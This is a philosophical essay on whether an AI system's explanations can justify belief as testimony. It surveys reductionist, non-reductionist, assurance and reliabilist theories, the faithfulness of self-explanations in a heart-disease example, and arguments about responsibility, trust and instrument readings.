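# Whether an AI system's explanations can justify belief as testimony

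## Testimony, justification and what an AI explanation claims

AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions in ordinary language and often give reasons for their answers. People often believe these explanations. When one person believes another in this way, philosophers say that the speaker has given testimony, and a branch of epistemology (the study of knowledge and reasonable belief) asks when a hearer is right to accept it. It is disputed whether an AI system's explanation is testimony, like a person's word, or a sign that the reader has to interpret, like a thermometer reading. The reader needs some basis for believing it in either case, but the basis may differ.

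*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) describes a boy who saw 17 doctors about chronic pain and received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. It compares this with a more ordinary case, in which someone shows a rare skin lesion to a specialist and accepts her judgment. The person with the lesion can rely on the specialist's training and professional standing. It is less clear what the boy's mother could rely on, apart from the text on the screen.

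### Testimony, justification and defeaters

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any statement, sworn or not, that a speaker offers to others as true and that can lead a hearer to believe something because the speaker said it. Most people's belief about their own birth date rests on testimony, since they cannot remember being born and rely on their parents' word and on a certificate that a registrar filled in. A doctor's diagnosis is also testimony. But a patient who infers from her doctor's hoarse voice that he has a cold is not relying on testimony, because her belief is based on how he sounds rather than on what he says.

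Philosophers disagree about what else a statement needs to count as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main proposals. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book shaped much of the modern debate, requires that the statement be evidence for what the speaker says, that the speaker have the competence or credentials to state it truly, and that the audience need evidence on an unresolved question. Critics find this too strict. Someone who knows nothing about the matter and announces that people often burst into flames has provided no evidence, but he still seems to have testified, though badly. Peter Graham requires only that the speaker offer the statement as evidence, want the audience to think him competent and believe the question to be open. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which a speaker reasonably intends to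 convey information through an act of communication, from hearer testimony, in which a hearer reasonably takes such an act as conveying it.

The choice among these definitions affects whether a machine can testify. Graham's requires a speaker with intentions and beliefs, and it is controversial whether any AI system has them. Lackey's hearer testimony requires an act of communication but no particular intention to inform. The dispute predates ChatGPT. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes an example that Christopher Green discussed in 2006, in which a credit card company's computer-generated voice telephones a customer about suspicious activity on her account. The customer surely learns something from the call. Green counts it as testimony because she uses the same ability, and forms the same belief with the same epistemic status, as she would if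 a clerk had called. His opponents reply that testimony is a speech act and that machines cannot perform speech acts. Some hold that only a speaker who can be held responsible for a statement can testify.

A belief is justified if it is reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. Suppose a competent doctor looks at a scan and tells a patient that her wrist is broken, but the laboratory has swapped two patients' scans and her wrist is fine. The patient is justified in believing the doctor, even though the belief is false. If she had relied on a horoscope instead, her belief would have been unjustified even if her wrist really was broken.

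A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. The patient might hear that a second doctor sees no fracture on the scan, which is evidence against the diagnosis. Or she might hear about the swapped scans, in which case the diagnosis could still be right, but she would have lost her reason for believing it. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. For example, a man who finds an unfamiliar date on his birth certificate should doubt the date he has always celebrated, until he learns that the registrar made a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes defeaters that a hearer already believes, those she would believe if she had inquired as she should, and facts that undermine her belief although she is unaware of them. In an example of the third kind, a visitor happens to ask the one reliable informant in a town full of unreliable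 ones. Some philosophers doubt that facts she is unaware of weaken her justification.

### Four theories of why a hearer may believe

The theories below answer slightly different questions, and some philosophers combine them. Reductionism and non-reductionism disagree about what a hearer must have before believing a speaker. The assurance view and reliabilism are about what justifies her belief once she forms it.

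Reductionism is the view that a hearer needs independent evidence of a speaker's reliability before believing the speaker. David Hume gave the classic statement in *Of Miracles* in 1748. He argued that our confidence in witnesses comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony", much as we expect better weather in June than in December because of past years. Experience has shown that people have fairly good memories, some inclination to tell the truth and a sense of shame when caught in a lie. If it hadn't, we would give their word no weight. Trust should therefore rise and fall with the evidence. Hume says it should fall when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

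A hearer would struggle to check whether testimony in general is reliable, because most of what she could check it against is more testimony. Elizabeth Fricker concedes this in *Against Gullibility* (1994) and defends a weaker requirement, local reductionism, on which the hearer needs grounds only for thinking that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement. A trustworthy speaker is both sincere and competent, where being competent means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true. Hearers should always monitor for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, though Fricker thinks they mostly do so without noticing. While monitoring, a hearer may presume sincerity. She may also presume competence on subjects that people nearly always get right, such as their own name or what they had for breakfast. On other subjects she needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities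 and circumstances. A diagnosis seems to fall among these, so a patient should know at least that the person giving it is a doctor.

Under reductionism, the hearer must supply nearly all of the justification for believing testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics think this standard is too strict. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without the experience to judge whether their parents are reliable, and a traveller in a strange country seems justified in believing a passer-by who tells her that her hotel is three blocks away.

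Non-reductionism is the view that a hearer may believe a speaker by default, unless there is a defeater. Thomas Reid defended it by pointing to children. If people learned to trust from experience, trust would be weakest in small children and grow with age, but children start out trusting and learn caution from experience. Coady argues that someone who landed among Martians could not begin to interpret their words without assuming that their remarks generally fitted the things around them, so testimony that anyone can interpret must be generally reliable. Tyler Burge argues that an intelligible statement presented as true is, on its face, the product of a rational source, and that the hearer is entitled to accept it because reason is a guide to truth. On these views the hearer needs little more than to have no undefeated defeater, although some versions also expect her to stay alert for one.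 Burge's argument assumes that a rational source lies behind the words. Fluent text from a language model calls that assumption into question, because it is intelligible and reads as if someone were presenting it as true, but may not come from a rational source.

Neither Coady's argument nor Burge's is secure. Against Coady, Graham has described a community whose members understand one another perfectly but have such poor perception and memory that most of their beliefs about anything beyond their immediate surroundings are false, so their testimony is easy to interpret but generally wrong. Against Burge, critics ask why a hearer may assume that the speaker's faculties are working properly. A default right to believe also raises the worry about gullibility in Fricker's title, since it appears to cover an anonymous blogger's claims as long as nothing counts against them. Emmanuel Smith (2023)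 raises a different objection in *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, where he imagines a customer in a coffee shop who overhears a student say that the Jaguars beat the Titans. The customer reasons that if the Jaguars had won, the student would have said so, and that since the student did say so, they must have won. This inference is fallacious, and Smith concludes that the speaker's word cannot be sufficient by itself, because a hearer must also reach the belief in a proper way.

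The assurance view, whose best-known defenders are Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, holds that testimony gives a reason to believe because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. According to Hinchman, a speaker who tells a hearer something intends her to gain a reason to believe it, intends her to recognise that intention, and intends the reason to come directly from her recognising it. The hearer must recognise all of these intentions. Defenders of the view contrast an assurance with a fingerprint, which is evidence that its owner was present whether or not he meant to leave it. Because nobody can assure another person of something by accident, they infer that an assurance is not evidence but a different sort of reason. The view requires the speaker to have intentions about another person's mind and to stand behind the statement. It requires less of the hearer, although Sanford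 Goldberg has pointed out that she may still have a duty to choose carefully whom she relies on, as a client must when choosing a lawyer. Critics object that an eavesdropper, to whom nobody has given any assurance, seems just as well placed as the intended hearer to believe the statement.

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Testimony involves at least two processes. One leads the speaker to make the statement, and another is how the hearer takes it in, including her ability to notice that something is wrong. Reliabilists disagree about which of the two counts, or whether both do. The hearer generally does not have to know that the processes are reliable, as long as they are. The speaker has to be right often enough, but under the basic theory she does not need to have any intentions or accept responsibility.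 This makes reliabilism the easiest of the four views to extend to a machine.

Reliabilism about testimony has its own difficulties. David Barnett imagines a driver who hears from Rebecca that one motorway is congested and from Umar that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar is not, but the driver has no reason to prefer either. Versions of reliabilism that base justification on the speaker's track record seem to imply that he is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which is hard to accept given that the two look the same to him. It is also unclear how to describe the process whose reliability matters. A single belief can result from asking a chatbot, asking this chatbot about the heart, and asking it about the heart of a woman under forty, and these could have quite different success rates.

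### What people call an AI explanation

People use the word "explanation" for at least four kinds of AI output. One is an account of a subject other than the system itself, such as why arteries harden or how a tax works. A reader can treat it roughly as she would an encyclopedia article.

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. A user typically gets one by asking "why?" after the answer. The model then generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer, and this process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes how the model produced the answer.

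A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that a model writes for its own use before answering. The trace is part of the model's input when it writes the answer, so it can affect the answer, whereas a self-explanation written afterwards cannot. A trace does not fit easily into the category of testimony, because testimony is a statement that a speaker offers to others. The same is true of a person's private working notes, from which a colleague may learn a great deal without being told anything.

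Finally, separate software can produce a description of a model. A program might alter one entry at a time in a patient's record, run the model on each altered record and list how much the model's estimate changed. The model did not write this description. The natural comparison is with a measuring instrument, so the question is whether the program is accurate, even if it prints its results as sentences.

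### The heart-disease example and its three claims

Suppose a model reads a patient's record and reports that she has heart disease. It cites her chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity), and adds that her age played no part. Here, "reports" and "cites" describe the text the model produced and leave open whether it has testified.

This output contains three claims. The answer claim is that the patient has heart disease. The support claim is that chest pain and an abnormal tracing are good reasons to think so. The process claim is that those two findings led the system to its answer and her age did not. The first two claims are about the patient and medicine, while the process claim is about the system.

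The three claims can be true or false in any combination. Suppose the patient has heart disease, and her pain and her tracing do point to it, but the model would have given a different answer if the same record had listed her age as 35 instead of 71. The answer and support claims are then true, but the process claim is false. Suppose instead that the model did rely on the pain and the tracing, and any cardiologist would have taken them seriously, but the pain comes from acid reflux and the odd tracing is harmless and normal for this patient. The process claim is true, and so is the support claim, because the findings were good evidence of heart disease even though she doesn't have it. The answer claim is false. Finally, suppose the pain comes from a bruised rib and the abnormal tracing from a loose electrode, and the record makes both facts plain. The model relied on these findings anyway,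 and the patient happens to have heart disease. The answer and process claims are then true, but the support claim is false.

The process claim can also be partly true. The pain and the tracing may both have moved the model towards its answer while her age moved it further. An explanation that cited only the two findings would then contain no false sentence, but it would mislead readers about how the system works. The explanation in the example also includes the claim that age did not matter, which someone could test. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the answer, and they have devised several ways to measure it.

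A human doctor, too, can make the right diagnosis and give sound reasons for it while being mistaken about what made her think of it. The four kinds of explanation differ in which of the three kinds of claim they contain. An account of a subject contains no process claim, so it can be wrong but not unfaithful. A description from separate software may contain only process claims. Self-explanations often contain all three. Readers of a reasoning trace tend to add a process claim themselves, by assuming that the trace records how the system reached its answer.

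The most important claim depends on the reader. The patient wants to know whether she has heart disease and whether the findings support that diagnosis, since her treatment depends on it. The support claim is useful to her because another doctor can look at the tracing and judge whether it is abnormal. If the diagnosis and the reasons are sound, it matters little to her care that her age influenced the model. But if she learns that the model reports heart disease for nearly everyone over seventy, regardless of their tracings, she has a defeater for relying on its report and would do better to rely on the findings alone.

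A hospital official deciding whether the system should read the next ten thousand records, by contrast, needs the process claim, because it bears on what the system will do with patients it has not yet seen. A model that relies heavily on age may miss heart disease in a woman of 35 with the same pain and the same tracing, and the official could not detect this risk from a long run of correct diagnoses in older patients.

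## Arguments that only an accountable speaker can testify

A patient who cannot read an electrocardiogram, or an official who cannot inspect the model, may have only the AI system's explanation to go on. If a doctor had given the explanation, they could take her word for it. Several philosophers argue that an AI system cannot testify, because testimony requires a kind of speaker that no machine can be. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions about anyone who testifies: that she intends to convey something, that others can judge her as a rational and responsible agent, and that a hearer can trust her as one person trusts another.

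Each assumption supports an argument that testimony requires a feature AI systems lack, so their output is not testimony. One could reply that AI systems do have the feature, but most of the replies below question whether testimony requires it. A separate question is whether a reader might have good reason to believe a machine's output even if it isn't testimony.

### Intention

According to the argument from intention, what AI systems produce is not testimony, because a speaker testifies only if she means to tell her hearer something, and AI systems have no intentions.

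Elizabeth Fricker, the defender of local reductionism, has applied this reasoning to machines much simpler than a language model. In a 2015 paper that Freiman quotes, she discusses recorded announcements of train times and automated telephone messages. Philosophers distinguish the way dark clouds mean rain, which involves nobody's intentions, from the way a person means something by her words. A station announcement sounds like a person telling travellers something, but nobody is speaking to them when it plays, and Fricker calls it "fake testimony". In her view, though, a traveller who finds out that the voice is automated has the same basis as before for believing what she hears.

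This concession limits the argument. If the traveller may go on believing the recording, the missing intention affects what philosophers should call the announcement but perhaps not what she should believe. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes a similar point from Freiman and Boaz Miller (2020), who ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. The message has the same function in both cases, and passengers learn from it in the same way.

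This concession may not extend to chatbots. A railway decides what its announcements will say, connects them to its timetable and receives complaints when they are wrong. Travellers roughly know this, which gives them a reason to believe the recording even though no one is speaking. When a language model generates a sentence saying that a diagnosis was based on chest pain, nobody has chosen or checked that sentence. So hearers apparently do not need a speaker who intends each statement, but without one they may need another reason to believe it.

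In Jennifer Lackey's best-known example, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher thinks that the theory of evolution is false but recognises that the scientific evidence favours it. She considers it her duty to teach what the evidence supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to gain knowledge, even though she does not believe the statement and therefore does not know it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of a speaker's statements matters, not whether she believes them. Fricker disagrees and holds that testimonial knowledge should come from a speaker who knows the matter. Lackey replied in *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015) that the theory of testimony should focus on reliability.

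Like the teacher, a language model can produce a true and well-supported sentence without believing it. But the teacher intends to tell her pupils something, so her case suggests that a speaker can testify without belief, not that one can testify without intention. She also passes on intact the conclusions of biologists who know them to be true, which reached her through textbooks.

Language models learn from text written by people, many of whom knew their subject. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model inherits from this text "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", and that the human history behind its words supports them only if the corrections people made survive training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where they got it from or what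 counted against it. If so, a model could reproduce the way cardiologists explain a diagnosis without preserving whose conclusion it was or whether anyone had since withdrawn it.

Lackey's definition of testimony is more useful to a defender of machine testimony than her example, because it includes hearer testimony, which requires only an act of communication that others reasonably take as conveying information. A woman who notes in her private diary that the bridge was down in March does not intend to inform anyone, but a historian who finds the diary a century later can reasonably take the entry as information about the bridge. A self-explanation might qualify in the same way, since it is a clear statement in reply to a question and readers take it as conveying what it says. Whether they are reasonable to do so may vary with the claim, and for process claims it depends on how well models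 describe their own workings.

Lackey does not draw this conclusion herself. In another passage Freiman quotes, she writes that "testimonial beliefs are acquired from persons", who differ from other sources in having intentions, desires, goals and motives. She uses "person" broadly enough to include nonhuman animals, but not devices. This restriction fits poorly with the rest of her definition. The diarist's motives did nothing to inform the historian, so it is hard to see why the same words would not count as testimony if they came from something without motives. Lackey could answer that the diarist at least performed an act, whereas a machine performs none. The argument would then shift from the intention to inform someone to what it takes to perform an act of assertion, which is where the argument from responsibility starts.

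### Responsibility and the testimony gap

The link between testimony and responsibility is old. Freiman cites Steven Shapin's history of science in 17th-century England, where investigators relied on the word of gentlemen because they supposed that a gentleman, unlike a merchant or a labourer, was under no economic pressure to lie. On Shapin's account, instruments cannot testify because they have no moral character. Sanford Goldberg gives a modern version, in which a speaker can testify only if others can assess the speaker as a rational and responsible agent. He observes that if a computer produces false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program, not the computer.

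Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, develop this observation into an argument about reasons for belief. Most writers on the ethics of AI agree that machines are not morally responsible for what they do. Many also worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm that no human could have predicted or controlled, so nobody is to blame. Sparrow and Flenady argue that anyone who accepts that machines are not morally responsible must also accept a "testimony gap".

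They take their account of assertion from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an act by which the speaker takes on commitments. If she asserts that a pipe is pure copper, she is committed to its conducting electricity and to its not being aluminium. She should also justify the claim to anyone who challenges it, and act as though it is true. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't know that he ought to grab his favourite toy and run, so he does not grasp what he has said and cannot really mean it.

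With this account in place, the argument has the following steps:

1. To assert something is to take responsibility for justifying it and for acting in line with it.
2. Only an agent that others can hold responsible can do this.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. Therefore machines cannot assert anything, and so cannot testify.
5. Therefore a machine's output, taken by itself, gives nobody a reason to believe it.

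Sparrow and Flenady argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for beings that could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and we can recognise such feelings only in creatures with expressive faces and bodies. They acknowledge that this argument is controversial, but they do not need it, because other philosophers have reached the same conclusion in other ways, for example by arguing that computers have no mental states.

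Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" reliably when it sees something red. A person who says the same words applies a concept, and is committed to the thing being coloured and not green. The parrot has no such commitments, so Brandom thinks it functions at most as a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady regard AI outputs in the same way. On their view, the outputs may correspond to the facts, but they do not describe anything and have no conceptual content.

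Unlike the parrot, language models can produce the further statements. Sparrow and Flenady note that ChatGPT will sometimes report that red things are coloured and cannot also be green. They reply that it cannot stop when a light turns red or answer for failing to stop. The point about action has become less convincing, because AI agents now act on what they write, for example by repairing a software fault they have just reported, and driverless cars stop at red lights. The point about answering for a failure remains more convincing, because it does not depend on how much a system can do. This suggests that the argument is stronger as a point about responsibility than as one about understanding.

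### Whether output that nobody vouches for is worthless

Sparrow and Flenady conclude from the testimony gap that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine. But the parrot seems to be a counterexample. Someone who has observed the bird for a month and hears it squawk in the next room has a good reason to think that there is something red in there. Brandom agrees, because the squawks and the red things are reliably correlated. Sparrow and Flenady also allow that a person may observe a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track something and form beliefs on that basis.

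They could make these statements consistent by treating the observer as the person who vouches, and they do say that she is responsible for relying on the machine. But then anyone with evidence that a machine is reliable can vouch for it to herself, and the requirement rules out only those who believe machines without any evidence. If someone else has to vouch, the requirement is too strong, because a castaway alone with the parrot could learn from it.

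The argument does support the weaker conclusion that machine output gives a different kind of reason. When a person says that something is red, her hearer can use what she said as a premise. With the parrot, the hearer has to reason from the fact that it squawked, together with evidence that its squawks correlate with red things. The difference shows when somebody challenges the belief, because a hearer who relied on the person can refer the challenger to her, and she has to defend the claim, while a hearer who relied on the parrot has to defend it himself.

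Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point using John McDowell's distinction between an excuse and a justification. A doctor who answers a challenge with "the machine said so" has offered an excuse for her mistake, but she has not justified the diagnosis. To do that, she would have to explain why the machine's outputs on such matters deserve belief. This applies especially to explanations, because a correlation between a model's diagnoses and patients' diseases is not evidence that the model's account of how it reached those diagnoses is true.

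According to Sparrow and Flenady, people seldom notice the testimony gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for the machine already. A patient who believes a blood-pressure monitor is relying on the company that calibrated it and perhaps on a regulator. Sparrow and Flenady think people with suitable qualifications and position could vouch for AI systems too. These might come from membership of a professional body or a history of sound judgment. Someone vouching for a machine does not always need a complete explanation of how it works, and it may be enough that she has found it reliable over time, provided that others can assess her reasons. The community may later change its mind, much as judges can revise earlier decisions, so Sparrow and Flenady say people can plaster over the gap but never close it.

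This arrangement suits specialised systems better than general ones. A radiologist could reasonably vouch for a program that only looks for fractures. A chatbot will answer questions about almost anything, so probably no one has observed it over the whole range, and chatbot companies commonly warn users that the answers may be wrong. Sparrow and Flenady also worry that if people insist someone must be responsible, they may unjustly blame a person who never endorsed the output and had no way to check it.

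US courts face a practical version of this problem. The Federal Rules of Evidence restrict hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it says, and define a "declarant" as the person who made the statement. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to these rules, considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. In August 2025 it released a proposed Rule 707 for comment, which would have held machine-generated evidence to the reliability standards for expert testimony when a party offered it without an expert. The comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and revised it for further study. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but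 in exceptional circumstances a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026), a law firm's note, describes an October meeting at which expert panellists struggled to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by 3 November officials were moving towards shelving the project. The exception for validation tests suggests that the committee saw an expert as the usual way to establish a system's reliability, but thought the system's output could still have value without one.

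### Sanctions, and whether the owner is the speaker

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it interacts with can sanction it. They think a language model fails the descriptive condition if it has only had pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. If developers train the model further to give correct answers or stay close to trustworthy sources, its outputs may have a descriptive function, but they argue that it still fails the sanction condition.

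Butlin and Viebahn describe how speakers are sanctioned in a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025). On their account, people keep track of a speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for her. They consider two early chatbots, Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow. Users can mark down a chatbot's answers and send that feedback to the system, but they argue that this isn't bad for the chatbot, because it has no interests. They would have to revise this verdict if some AI system turned out to have interests.

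It is not obvious why a hearer should care whether a speaker has something to lose. Sanctions help her by making speakers more careful, and retraining might make a model more accurate without being bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that assertion is a social practice in which people can respond to speakers who mislead them. A traveller can complain to the friend who gave her bad directions and stop believing him, and he will probably mind. Only a model's developer can retrain it, and the developer may never hear about the mistake. This is a good reason to think that assertion involves more than accuracy, but a reader who knew that a model was accurate would still have a reason to believe it.

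If the machine cannot be responsible, one might say that its owner or maker is the real speaker. Butlin and Viebahn discuss using AI systems to generate assertions on behalf of human beings. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, if with anyone, and Green and Michel assigned it in 2022 to the engineers who design the systems. The idea works well for an airline's chatbot that tells a customer about the refund policy, because she would expect the airline to stand by what the chatbot said.

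Löhr argues that it works badly for a chatbot that continues to learn from its user. He imagines a future version of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, with a manual warning that it will need about a year to adapt to its owner. If she orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology, and Alexa is only an intermediary. But if Alexa tells her the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn the oven on at six as she asked, Löhr thinks she would have no grounds for resenting Amazon. The company is responsible if it sells her a defective product, but this one isn't defective, because it is supposed to make mistakes while it learns. Also, no engineer controlled the particular statement or could have predicted it.

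Löhr describes the missing responsibility as one that speakers have towards particular people. Someone who tells a friend that the bank is open on Sundays is responsible to that friend for the truth of the claim, whereas a drunk driver who causes an accident is responsible to society at large. Amazon can accept this general kind of responsibility for its product without having told a particular user anything about the weather.

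These examples depend on a product that keeps changing after the sale and on a warning to expect errors. A company has more control over a chatbot whose model it has finished training. The warning may also excuse less than Löhr supposes. If a newspaper announced on its front page that its reporters were still learning, readers would still treat the newspaper as the source of its reports. But Löhr is right that being responsible for a product differs from being responsible for a sentence. A company might pay for any harm its chatbot causes without having read the sentence that a particular user believed. It would be odd to say that the company had asserted that sentence, particularly if nobody there had an opinion about its subject.

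Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots or accept that chatbots do not really speak. He prefers to broaden it. Others have suggested intermediate categories, such as Freiman's "AI-testimony" and Williams and Bayne's "proto-assertion" in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). A broader notion of responsibility would not by itself give readers a reason to believe what chatbots produce. When Löhr's Alexa gets the time of a film wrong, it apologises and promises to be more careful, but this helps its owner only if it then makes fewer mistakes.

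### Trust and betrayal

A woman whose alarm clock fails may be annoyed, but if a friend promised to wake her and didn't bother, she may feel betrayed. Annette Baier used this difference in 1986 to separate trust from mere reliance. Trust, she wrote, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Karen Jones developed the account ten years later and concluded that "trusting is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". Freiman quotes both in setting out the argument from trust. In this argument, accepting testimony requires trust in the speaker, we can trust only something that could betray us, and machines cannot betray anyone, so machines cannot testify, even if they are never wrong.

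The premise that accepting testimony requires this kind of trust is doubtful. A detective might believe an informer she despises because he has always been right before and has nothing to gain by lying. If he is wrong, she will be disappointed but will hardly feel betrayed. He still seems to have testified. A defender of the argument could reply that the detective is using the informer as evidence, not taking his word. But reductionists think hearers need this sort of evidence for all testimony, so the reply will not persuade them.

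Betrayal has more to do with how people are entitled to react to a false statement than with whether they were reasonable to believe it. Suppose a doctor reads one patient's scan and tells her that her heart is healthy, a model does the same for another patient, and both are wrong. The patients had equally good evidence that their sources were accurate. The first is entitled to resent the doctor for being careless, while the second can only regret having used the model, but this does not make the first patient's belief more reasonable. Trust might matter indirectly, because a doctor who knows that a patient is depending on her has a motive to check the scan again. The patient's reason for belief is then that the doctor is likely to be careful, and a machine might be accurate for some other reason.

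Another response is that people who seem to trust machines are really trusting other people. In an example Freiman cites from Gloria Origgi, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse is trusting the people who built it and those who maintain it. Sparrow and Flenady similarly conclude that we can rely on machines only to the extent that we trust each other. The bridge example is less helpful for language models, because developers usually cannot predict how a model will answer a particular question, whereas engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear.

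Almotahari argues that the relationship between speaker and hearer helps to explain how knowledge passes between them. If he is right, a computer's announcement would not inform passengers in the way a person's does, which answers the airport loudspeaker objection. In the best cases of assertion, he says, a speaker considers what her hearer is trying to find out and tries to get it right for him. He calls this discursive respect. Respect in a joint activity has to be mutual, because someone who benefits from it without returning it is taking advantage of the other person. Since we do not owe language models this kind of respect, Almotahari infers that they do not have it for us, and therefore that they cannot cooperate in conversation or make assertions. He suggests that they might transmit knowledge as reliable clocks do.

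The inference from what we owe models to what models are like is open to question. Someone might think that models take account of what users want to know, since they adapt their answers to it, but deny that we owe them any respect in return. Almotahari also says that his use of "assertion" is partly a decision about terminology. Even if he is right that models cannot assert anything in his sense, an answer produced without discursive respect can still be true, relevant and clear, and a reader with evidence of these qualities would have a reason to believe it.

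*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) tries to keep the useful parts of the idea of a trustworthy speaker without attributing beliefs, intentions or moral agency to models. It takes two components from philosophical accounts of testimony (competence, and responsiveness to the people who depend on the source) and asks what conditions must hold for professionals to rely on a system's output. It also uses Edward Craig's account of the good informant, who must be competent and show some detectable sign that helps an inquirer judge whether to rely on her. A doctor's licence is such a sign, but the fluency of an AI explanation is a poor one because a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

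## Other ways to classify beliefs formed from AI statements

If AI systems cannot testify, the beliefs people form by reading their output must be classified some other way. The output does not fit well with instrument readings, the obvious alternative, because instruments such as thermometers do not produce sentences or give reasons. Several philosophers have therefore proposed categories between testimony and instrument readings, or have drawn the boundary between the two differently. Some of these proposals affect what a reader may believe, while others mainly affect what people call the output and whom they can blame when it is wrong.

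### Instruments that produce sentences

On the instrument view, someone who believes a chatbot's answer is like someone who reads the time from a clock. The view is attractive because it does not require the machine to have intentions or responsibilities. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, takes the view's conditions from Ernest Sosa, who holds that the instrument must be reliable in the situation and that the user must have some reason to assume it is. The user might have seen it give good results many times, or have heard from others that it works.

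Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, object that no instrument is perfectly accurate. Even an atomic clock deviates slightly from the standard second, so strictly speaking no clock is reliable. Iizuka replies that a person who sees 1:55:06 on a clock normally believes only that it is about 1:55. That person interprets the reading, as does someone who sets her clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late and then subtracts the ten minutes. Iizuka concludes that an instrument needs stability rather than reliability, meaning that its output must vary in a constant way with how things are. An owner can learn the time from a clock that is always ten minutes fast, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast.

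Freiman raises a harder objection, that theories of instruments deal with signs and indicators and barely cover the content of sentences. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its owner can compare it with other thermometers, but a language model can produce sentences about anything, and success with one kind of sentence may not carry over to another. A hospital that had checked the model's diagnoses would therefore have calibrated it for the answer claim but not for the process claim. A defender of the instrument view could accept this and treat the explanation as three readings, each needing its own calibration.

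### Robot testimony and AI-testimony

Wheeler (2020) argues in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* that at least some robots can testify. According to Iizuka, Wheeler's criterion is the ability to deceive or withhold information depending on the situation, and a robot's testimony justifies belief only if the robot is reliable. The criterion has some appeal because it excludes instruments like thermometers, which may be wrong but cannot show the temperature to one person and hide it from another, so their users never have to wonder whether they are withholding information.

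Iizuka doubts that chatbots such as ChatGPT have the ability to deceive. This doubt is less convincing for a chatbot that withholds certain information from customers on a company's instructions, though one could answer that the company is withholding it. A more serious problem is that the ability to deceive gives a reader a reason to be careful, not a reason to believe. In Wheeler's account, only the reliability requirement justifies the belief, and it would equally justify a belief based on an instrument. Wheeler also thinks the classification matters because how people treat a source of knowledge often has social and legal consequences, and this seems the better argument for it.

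Freiman wants to keep the distinction between people and machines. In 2023 he proposed a category of "technology-based beliefs", which come from a non-human source, as instrument readings do, but in sentences, as testimony does. Iizuka objects that this was only a rough sketch, with no account of when such beliefs are justified. In 2024 Freiman gave three conditions for what he calls AI-testimony:

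1. The output states something, or people who share its conventions can infer a statement from it, as drivers do from a siren.
2. An AI system generates the statement and an algorithm delivers it, with no other human directly involved.
3. Receiving it feels similar to receiving testimony from a person.

A recorded station announcement fails the second condition because people composed it in advance. A text message that a phone reads aloud also fails, because the sender wrote it. Freiman's example of a system that passes is Helen, a virtual assistant that looked up figures on the World Health Organization's dashboard and told users how many COVID-19 vaccine doses people had received. The third condition is a matter of degree, and a humanoid robot talking face to face satisfies it better than a chatbot does.

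The heart-disease explanation meets all three conditions, but so would a false explanation in the same style. Under Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony if the conditions hold and the statement is true. Taken literally, this would count a chatbot's lucky guess as a source of knowledge. He may have meant only to classify knowledge that a person has on other grounds, but those grounds would still need to be identified. The third condition does not help, because designers can make an output feel more human without making it more accurate. Freiman mentions, for example, chatbots that display their answers slowly, as if someone were typing.

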